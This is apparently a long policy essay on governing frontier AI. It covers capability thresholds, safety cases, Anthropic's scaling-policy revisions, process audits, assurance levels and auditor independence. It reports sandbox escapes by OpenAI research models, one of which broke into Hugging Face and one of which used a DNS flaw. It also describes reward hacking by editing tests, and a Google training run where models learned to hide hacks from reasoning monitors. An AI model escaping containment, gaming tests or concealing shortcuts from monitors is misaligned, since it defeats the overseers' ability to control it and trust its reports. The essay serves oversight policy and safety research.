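Developers have the best information for writing detailed requirements and can revise them quickly, but they also have an interest in leaving themselves discretion. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Ambiguous results require judgement, but an outsider would struggle to prove that the company had judged wrongly. California's SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their promises, which may encourage them to make vague promises that are harder to break.

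If a government set the same technical limits for every company, they would quickly go out of date. Between August and November 2025, METR raised its example threshold for automated AI research from projects that take an expert eight hours to projects that take 40 hours, and raised the matching security requirement by one level.

Standards bodies are better placed to keep technical details current, but their standards mostly cover how a company organises its risk management. OpenAI cites two of these, ISO 42001 and the risk framework from the American institute NIST. Neither sets a limit on how much help with a virus a model may give. The EU AI Act leaves room for more specific standards, since a developer can comply through a harmonised European standard instead of the Code, as Kodama and Chen note.

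OpenAI wants mandatory national rules based on capability, and wants frontier companies to develop shared standards with or without the government. On 30 November it proposed a series of common thresholds. At each one, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before continuing. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), from ai-today.org, the company left open both the first threshold and the evidence needed to pass. Companies would find these two points the hardest to agree on.

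The government should decide how much added risk is acceptable, because the public bears that risk. METR cites the example of a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Ten percent seems high for a power grid, but people can debate a limit more easily once it is written down. A technical body could turn the limit into capability thresholds and keep them current, and developers could choose their own safeguards as long as they showed that these worked.

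### Safety cases

A developer can present its evidence as a safety case, which is a structured argument that a model is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a company that wants its staff to use a new model for programming might argue that the model can't reach the internet from its sandbox, that monitors would notice if it tried, and that operators could stop it in time. Each claim needs its own evidence. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest claim, which is more useful than confirming that the company completed a list of tests.

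OpenAI moved towards this approach in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because new abilities emerge at each level of capability.

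On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. The reviews cover both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

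An incident in July shows how a reasonable safety case can go wrong. An OpenAI research model escaped a sandbox meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It got out through an internal service that OpenAI used to fetch software components. A safety case that relied on the sandbox would have failed, however carefully OpenAI had tested the rest of the sandbox.

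On 20 September, after OpenAI had begun strengthening its controls, containment failed again. Another model exploited a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but staff didn't stop the job until two and a half hours after the review began, 日本時事新聞 reports. That delay makes the claim about stopping the model in time look doubtful, although the claim about detection held up. OpenAI now stops such jobs automatically, and a central switch can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

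A safety case also needs a reviewer who is willing to reject it. If only the developer reviews the case, the decision to continue rests with a company that benefits from continuing. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, executives can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. For models that can automate AI research, METR's template would go further and require both a governance board and an outside organisation to approve the developer's safety case before staff could use the model.

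### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's policies are the best test so far of how useful thresholds are when developers set their own. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, specified the safeguards required at each level of capability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. GovAI adds that frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

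Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February without that commitment. It instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, published risk reports with outside review, and commitments that relate to competitors. By 26 May Anthropic had issued three more versions. SB 53 could not have prevented these changes, because it lets developers rewrite their frameworks.

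Anthropic argued that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Anthropic also said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks it had hoped for. Firstpost reports a further statement blaming "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. One board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

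Critics replied that a safety commitment means little if the developer drops it once it becomes burdensome. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now regard every developer's safety commitments as worthless. He also describes a worry that other companies have little reason to make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. From the company's stock market filing in October, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

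Anthropic's argument is strongest when rivals already sell an equally dangerous model, because a pause then removes little risk. It is weaker when the company is ahead, as it was when Mythos Preview came out about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. A pause then would have delayed the capability for everyone, if only for some months, and defenders could have used the time. A competitor's progress also does not make Anthropic's own weights harder to steal.

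OpenAI showed that short pauses are possible when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after the second escape. It said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. But stopping for eleven days to repair a known fault is a much smaller sacrifice than promising to wait for adequate safeguards, which might take years. Both companies now argue that lasting restraint needs shared rules. That argument serves their interests, but it is also a good reason for governments to set the thresholds.

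*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's position changed in the autumn on one of its own thresholds, which concerns AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In its October filing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had done so, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Yet in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

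Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. Declaring the threshold met based on a forecast was the cautious choice, because if Anthropic had waited to observe the doubling, the faster research would already have begun. METR, which had studied the company's internal data that autumn, also found a marked acceleration.

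Outsiders can't tell from the announcement alone how much protection it should bring. Under the 2023 policy, the company had to pause if it reached a threshold without adequate safeguards, but it now has more discretion. METR's template has a similar tier, which a developer reaches when its model speeds up AI development as much as doubling the speed of all its researchers would. That would probably happen before the pace of progress doubled, because progress also depends on computing power. At that tier, the developer would have to strengthen its security, tell the government and the public about the capability, and get outside approval for a safety case before its staff used the model. Some of those steps might be too strict, but anyone could check whether the developer had taken them.

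### The burden on smaller developers

Most of these safeguards cost about the same whoever builds the model. Suppose secure servers, constant monitoring and thousands of hours of attack testing cost $20 million a year. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion, but 40% for one that earns $50 million. Strict requirements could therefore protect the largest developers from competition, particularly if they also write the standards.

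The revenue thresholds in current laws spare small firms these costs, but revenue is a poor measure of added risk. In the illustration, the capable model adds four successes a year whether its developer has 50 employees or 5,000. If a small company builds a model that can help a novice make a weapon, it should have to use the same safeguards as Google.

Making compliance cheaper is easier to justify than making it optional. A government body could test small developers' models without charge, and developers could rent secure servers instead of building their own. The EU Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models also helps. A small developer can also avoid some of the most expensive requirements by keeping its model below the threshold that triggers them. METR's template would have developers remove hazardous biological and chemical data before training, to delay the point at which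 a model becomes dangerous. An accounting software company would lose very little by doing this, but a company that sells tools to virologists might lose its main product and would have to pay for the safeguards instead.

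## Auditing how developers build and manage their models

A model can pass every test even if its developer stores the weights on a poorly secured server, lets staff use an untested version, makes a mistake in training or ignores an engineer's warning. Outsiders can find such problems only by examining the company itself, which is the purpose of a process audit.

### Problems that start inside the company

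In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a New York Times report that staff had raised concerns about the models' cybersecurity months earlier and that the company ignored them. According to company emails that the newspaper saw, executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. An outside evaluator could have found that the model was good at hacking, but learning about the warnings required reading the company's messages or talking to its staff.

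Errors in training can be harder to see. A model that practises tasks for rewards sometimes finds a shortcut, such as editing a program's tests instead of fixing the program. Researchers call this reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch such shortcuts. Google avoids penalising a model for what it writes there, because the model might learn to keep taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

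*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which, by mistake, Google let a penalty meant for shortcuts also affect the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The model failed to mention 11.2% of its hacks at the start of the run and 36.4% at the end. If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

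An evaluator who tested only the finished model might have noticed somewhat more cheating but would have had no evidence of its cause. An evaluator who relied on the model's written reasoning could even have concluded that the model had improved. An auditor who checked the text the scoring process received could have found the mistake directly.

Google found this error itself, in a small run that was not part of any production model, so the case doesn't prove that developers need outside auditors to catch such errors. But Google also decided whether to publish it, and a developer that found the same fault in a model it was about to sell would have a strong reason not to disclose it.

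### An audit from scope to publication

Suppose a developer promises that no employee acting alone can copy the weights of its best model, and that staff can't use a new model until a safety team has approved it. An auditor would check whether the developer keeps both promises.

The auditor first decides which systems, risks and dates to cover. A developer that wants a clean report could limit the audit to its public product and leave out the research computers, where the newest model runs. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company and be free to adjust the scope when they find something unexpected.

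The auditor also needs criteria for judging a company. Brundage and colleagues propose using the company's own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. The company's policies are not enough on their own, because "approved by a safety team" could mean that one person clicked a button without reviewing the test results. An auditor who can set criteria might require the approver to have read the results and to have the power to refuse approval.

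Auditors also need access to records, systems and staff. For a deep audit, this could include the model's internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, records of decisions and interviews. Interviews matter because staff may have left things out of the records. If some material is too sensitive to hand over, a few auditors can read it on the developer's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could also summarise it, but the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

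Auditors can't read everything, so they take samples. Suppose the developer granted 2,000 requests for access to the weights in a year, and ten lacked the required second signature. A random sample of 60 requests would miss all ten about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). The auditor would have to check about 520 requests for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Looking where problems are likely is usually better. If eight of the ten came in the fortnight before a launch, when the developer granted 100 requests in total, the auditor could find all eight by reading those 100. This works only if the auditor chooses the sample and has a complete list to choose from.

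Auditors can test a security control directly, since a signed form doesn't prove that it works. For example, they can ask an employee, acting alone, to try to copy a harmless stand-in for the model weights, then check whether the system blocks the attempt and whether the security team notices. Drills can also test emergency procedures. If an auditor had staged a false alarm at OpenAI in August, they might have learned how long staff would take to stop a job when containment failed in September.

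Next, the developer reads a draft and corrects factual errors, such as the listing of a server that engineers had switched off in March. This step is fair to the developer, but it also lets it argue for gentler conclusions. Auditors can discourage that by recording every change and the reason for it.

The final report should state the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full version to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a summary or redacted version. The findings hold only while the audited systems remain largely unchanged, so a company that replaces its access controls after an audit shouldn't keep citing it.

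### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. Each level indicates how much confidence an audit supports, given how much access the auditors had and how much they relied on the developer's word.

| Level | What the auditors assume | Access they need | Readiness |
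|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the developer tells them is true | Limited non-public information, mostly about a particular system | The peak of current practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Less of it, because they check more claims themselves | More non-public information, including about risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Little, because they check most important claims directly | The full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
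| AAL-4 | The developer may be trying to deceive them | Enough to rule out any deception that would change the conclusions | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer says it has no model more capable than the one it sells. At AAL-1, the auditor might test the model on sale and largely accept the developer's word that it has nothing more capable. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare the claim with records of computing use and ask staff which models they work with. At AAL-3, the auditor might search the developer's systems directly instead of relying on extracts the developer prepared. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to allow for forged records and coached staff, and would need evidence the developer couldn't fake, perhaps from measurements of the chips themselves.

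Nobody can yet do this for a whole frontier developer. Its data centres may hold hundreds of thousands of chips, and no established way exists to confirm what they have all been computing without exposing the company's secrets. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are out of reach for both technical and organisational reasons, and they want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research and early pilots.

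An auditor with this much access would hold the secrets of several competitors, which would make it a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

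For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report, but said that its practices at the time would not have been robust to a developer trying to game the review. AAL-2 is still useful because haste and carelessness are probably more common than elaborate fraud, and auditors can find a missing signature or an ignored warning even if they cannot rule out fraud.

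### METR's work at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

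The data included scores for unreleased models. METR also learned when these models became available to most employees, so it could place them on the same timeline as the public ones. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR also neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

Partway through the work, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

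METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the evidence was that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'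 models.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. If the pace had exactly doubled, that share would mean AI alone had raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. That is close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, and the estimates are far too uncertain to show whether the company had crossed it.

The interviews and data were useful partly because staff impressions alone would have been misleading. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Brinsa notes that METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up ten experiments in an afternoon may still wait days for the computing power to run them, and the experiments may all fail.

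On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined what Anthropic had told the public in August. The company had written that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR had also read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

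METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, since its best estimate was below two. But the statement omitted how close to two the estimate was, and readers of the public version had no way to find out.

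METR had been more critical in the spring, when its review of Anthropic's February report found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One reason was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with problems in its sample size, questions and framing. Outside reviewers can evidently disagree in public with a developer that controls their access.

### What readers have to take on trust

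Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in both November publications. In the assessment of its research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

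Redactions can be lighter than this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, said that the redacted information was not important to its conclusions except where noted. A company has more reason to keep secret how fast its research is going, and why, than whether its agents might misbehave.

Readers of the November work can learn that Anthropic expressed less certainty in its private report than in its public one, because METR described both. But they have to trust METR's judgement about the hidden evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. METR had to trust that the scores it received were accurate and that nobody was withholding records it didn't know to ask for. METR's access looks like AAL-2 on the scale of Brundage and colleagues, but its coverage does not, because it studied one risk and did not audit, for example, how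 well Anthropic protects its weights.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outsiders can judge the evaluators too. Cotra warns that a company can more easily get away with choosing a friendly evaluator if evaluators publish only a verdict. Cotra worked on METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which included an appendix on methods but not the team's prompts or code.

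Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from the secrecy, and it decides what to remove. It would be better if a government body could read the full text and say publicly whether the redactions were justified.

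### The White House accord

In the United States, the main federal push for outside audits so far is a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after a meeting with President Trump. According to Duball, the companies would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to prevent hacking, bring in outside evaluators, and have an independent board committee review progress. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce them.

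The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed some with the White House's SI Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
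| End of December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

The companies thus have to hire their auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to apply. Each company also writes its own standards, so an auditor could find that a developer with low standards complied fully and that a stricter rival did not.

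The commitments also don't specify whether the auditor must examine internal deployment, the security of the weights or the training process, or what access the company has to provide. A developer could meet the deadline by hiring a firm to check one policy document. Anthropic already works with METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but it isn't clear whether an unpaid evaluator such as METR counts as a hired auditor.

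The auditors also have no deadline. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks (2.5 staff for eleven weeks) and covered one question at one company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects. If each took as long, auditing one company would take one person about two years, so a serious audit that began in January would probably need several people to finish by the summer.

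Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline or failing an audit. The deadlines still have some value, because journalists can ask on 1 January which companies have hired an auditor and whom they chose. It also helps that six companies agreed to the same dates, since a developer that pays for a careful audit on its own bears a cost its rivals avoid. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the September accord "a start", which is fair, but it could also give Congress a reason to wait.

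### Whether audits become paperwork

Critics of auditing worry that companies will learn what auditors check and produce the right documents without changing how they make decisions. Brundage and colleagues share this concern and warn against letting audits become "a checkbox exercise". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR also lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic.

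Cotra's deeper objection is that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. An auditor who checks such claims can confirm that a document exists but can't say much about safety. Cotra would rather have outside investigators work like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about the risks and looking for evidence in many ways.

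That criticism is convincing for questions about a model's motives, but it applies less to the rest of an audit. Auditors can already answer factual questions, such as whether one employee can copy the weights or whether a safety team saw the test results before staff began to use a model, while investigators work on the harder ones. The same people might do both, as long as they report the two kinds of result separately.

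Google's training error shows why an audit that inspects training runs is more useful than one that only checks policies. An auditor who looked at the settings of a few runs, chosen without Google's help, would have had a real chance of finding the error. If the auditor had only asked whether Google had a policy against penalising a model's written reasoning, Google could have answered yes and passed the check while the faulty run continued.

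Regulators can encourage the second kind of audit by requiring auditors to report which controls they tested, how they tested them and how many failed. They could also arrange for a developer to plant a few harmless faults, such as an approval without a second signature, and see how many the auditors find. Even a long, clean report would give little reassurance if the auditor had found only two of ten planted faults.

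## Who the auditors are, who pays them and who checks them

Under the White House accord, six companies have until the end of December 2026 to hire outside auditors, and each will choose its own. There are few candidates, and none covers everything: METR has expertise in autonomous models, SecureBio in biology, and the big consultancies in corporate controls. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia. Several of those authors work for organisations that might do the audits, including METR, so they have some stake in the market they recommend.

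### The conflict of interest

An auditor who writes a damaging report may lose next year's contract and deter other developers from hiring them. That risk can lead the auditor to accept a narrower scope or call a broken control "an area for improvement", even if nobody offers a bribe.

Developers can influence auditors through more than money, because they also decide what the auditor sees and often what the public reads. Even METR, which takes no payment, depends on developers for access and has had to let them approve or redact its reports.

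The July FRONTIER Act would let a large developer pay its yearly auditor, but the payment couldn't depend on the results, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill in September, the first time it had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic's confidential draft bill has a similar rule on pay, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Such a rule is sensible, but a developer can still pay in full for a harsh report and then hire a different auditor for the next one.

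### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit, and the factories normally hire and pay the auditors. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Yet plants often paid less for an audit than it cost to measure the pollution, which suggests that some auditors never took the measurements.

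Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, reported a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system, and the rest got a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
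- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plants. Half of these back-checks took place within ten days of the audit visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution as below the legal limit. The new system cut false reports by 80%, to roughly 6%. The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from finding more honest auditors.

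Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed, though they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because higher pay alone would not stop a plant from paying its auditor on the side, and an auditor who needs to be rehired gains from a reputation for leniency even if someone rechecks a few readings.

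### How much of this would work for AI

The authors warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and some findings in an AI audit are harder to check than pollution readings. A technician can repeat a pollution reading with the same instruments, and an inspector could likewise recheck whether 60 requests for access to a model's weights had both signatures. But two competent auditors might disagree about whether a safety team had enough authority, and their disagreement would not show that either had been dishonest.

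There are also far fewer companies. The top tier of the FRONTIER Act covers about five developers, each of which would get at least two reports a year. Rechecking 20% of those ten reports means rechecking two. If 29% of reports were false, the regulator would still find both sound about half the time (0.71² ≈ 0.50). Rechecking part of every report would work better.

Random assignment achieves little when only two or three auditors are qualified. An auditor with few clients also depends more on each one. If it has five equal clients and one leaves, it loses 20% of its revenue. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cap the share of revenue that an auditor may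 receive from any one developer. But an auditor that worked only for five developers would always get at least 20% of its revenue from the largest, so the cap would have to start high or auditors would need other work.

Central payment is the easiest part to copy. ARI proposes that developers pay their fees into a regulator-run fund, which would pay the auditors. This would only make the reports more honest. Gujarat's factories presumably cut pollution because they expected the regulator to act on the reports, whereas the White House accord has no penalties.

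### Enron and the oversight of auditors

Financial auditing has had the same conflict of interest for much longer. The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so a strict audit would have put both fees at risk.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The law also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, testified in favour of making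 companies change auditors regularly, but Congress declined to require it. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body would also need protection from the auditors it oversees. In 2019 the SEC fined the accounting firm KPMG $50 million, partly because it had hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect.

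### Four arrangements compared

The ratings in this table are judgements about how each arrangement would probably work for a handful of frontier developers.

| Arrangement | Independence | Skill | Speed | Security | Main route to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the developer (FRONTIER's yearly audit, White House accord) | Weak | Good, if the developer wants a serious audit | Can start within weeks | Developer sets the precautions | Fear of losing the next contract |
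| Government-approved verification organisation (FRONTIER's top tier, MONITOR) | Better, but weak if the developer chooses it | Potentially the best | Slow to start, quick afterwards | Several private bodies hold secrets | Competition to be the most lenient |
| Government evaluators inside the company (SAFE) | Strong against the company, weaker against politicians | Limited by public pay and hiring | Depends on staff numbers | Material can stay on site | Familiarity with the company; political pressure |
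| Public body that oversees private auditors (Brundage and colleagues, ARI's later phases) | Depends on who assigns and pays the auditors | Private specialists, with public inspectors | Slowest to build | More people need access | Staff moving between the overseer and the auditors |

The FRONTIER Act has some strong provisions on verification organisations. An applicant for a licence would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. Once licensed, it would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, and describe any limits on its access. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This is close to a Gujarat back-check, but the Under Secretary would not have to order any.

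The weak point is that each developer would still choose its verification organisation. Licensing sets a minimum standard, but a developer could pick the most lenient organisation that meets it.

A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to pose an unacceptable catastrophic risk, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, and perhaps to protect themselves by reporting every conceivable one. The threat is also less credible if only two or three verifiers hold licences, because revoking one might leave a developer with nobody to assess it. Arthur Andersen's collapse reduced the five largest accounting firms to four, which made it harder for a regulator to close another.

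MONITOR also relies on verification organisations, while SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies. In the announcement by Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Maloy calls for "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. Evaluators who work inside a company can notice problems early, and the company doesn't have to send its secrets anywhere. But they may spend years beside the people they are checking. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own experiment is more encouraging, because the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would also help.

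None of the statutory schemes would start quickly. FRONTIER allows 180 days to write the licensing rules. If the first licence followed six months later, the largest developers would then have up to a year to hire a verifier, so the deadline would fall about two years after the bill became law. Most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to start.

### Competing verifiers or government testers

Fathom, a non-profit, developed the model of independent verification and campaigns for it. It says philanthropists fund it and it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier labs. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so detailed, fixed rules will fail. In the reactions Congresswoman Lori Trahan collected, he calls instead for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes".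 Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, adds that private specialists have more expertise and capacity, while the Commerce Department can concentrate on licensing them and on emergencies.

A private verifier can pay closer to industry salaries, whereas CAISI has had only $10 million a year. Rival verifiers might also find flaws in each other's methods, and FRONTIER would revoke the licence of any verifier whose methods had become obsolete.

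Competition among verifiers improves accuracy only if somebody measures accuracy and rewards it. In Gujarat, competition drove prices below the cost of an honest audit. Real-world outcomes are a poor measure of accuracy because catastrophes are rare. Suppose a careless verifier's client has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and a careful verifier's client has a 0.1% chance. After ten years, the careless verifier would still have about a 90% chance of a clean record (0.99¹⁰), compared with 99% for the careful one. Planted faults and repeated tests would distinguish the two verifiers much sooner.

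In its reading of OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology raised the case for direct government testing. That case rests partly on the small number of developers and on the government's classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers. The institute admits that the government lacks access to the models, the latest methods and the developers' talent, and that it also lacks workable arrangements for clearances and for sharing data between agencies.

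The institute's list understates the risk of political interference. A government evaluator does not depend on developers for contracts, but it answers to an administration that might favour one company or want a rival's launch delayed. White House officials have reportedly already asked CAISI's staff to report to them informally. Publishing the tests and letting outsiders see how evaluators applied them would make such interference harder to hide.

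ARI proposes using both government and private examiners. At first, the government would examine every covered developer, with a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. If enough accredited verifiers became available, each developer would also hire one for every type of risk. Later, the developer and the government could each choose a private verifier to examine each risk. Any marked difference between two examinations would prompt a review. This is the closest of the proposals to Gujarat's back-checks, though the developer would still choose one of the two examiners.

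ARI would also permanently leave it to government to judge whether a developer's safety framework is good enough, while FRONTIER would leave that to the verification organisations. ARI's division of labour is better. Private auditors can check whether a company followed its framework, but a firm selected by that company should not decide how much risk the public should bear.

### Changing jobs and disclosing money

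Most people who understand how a frontier developer works have worked for one or might want to. An auditor who hopes to be hired by the company has a reason to be lenient, and one who recently left it may be examining a system they designed. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction, and ARI would apply restrictions to government examiners as well as private ones.

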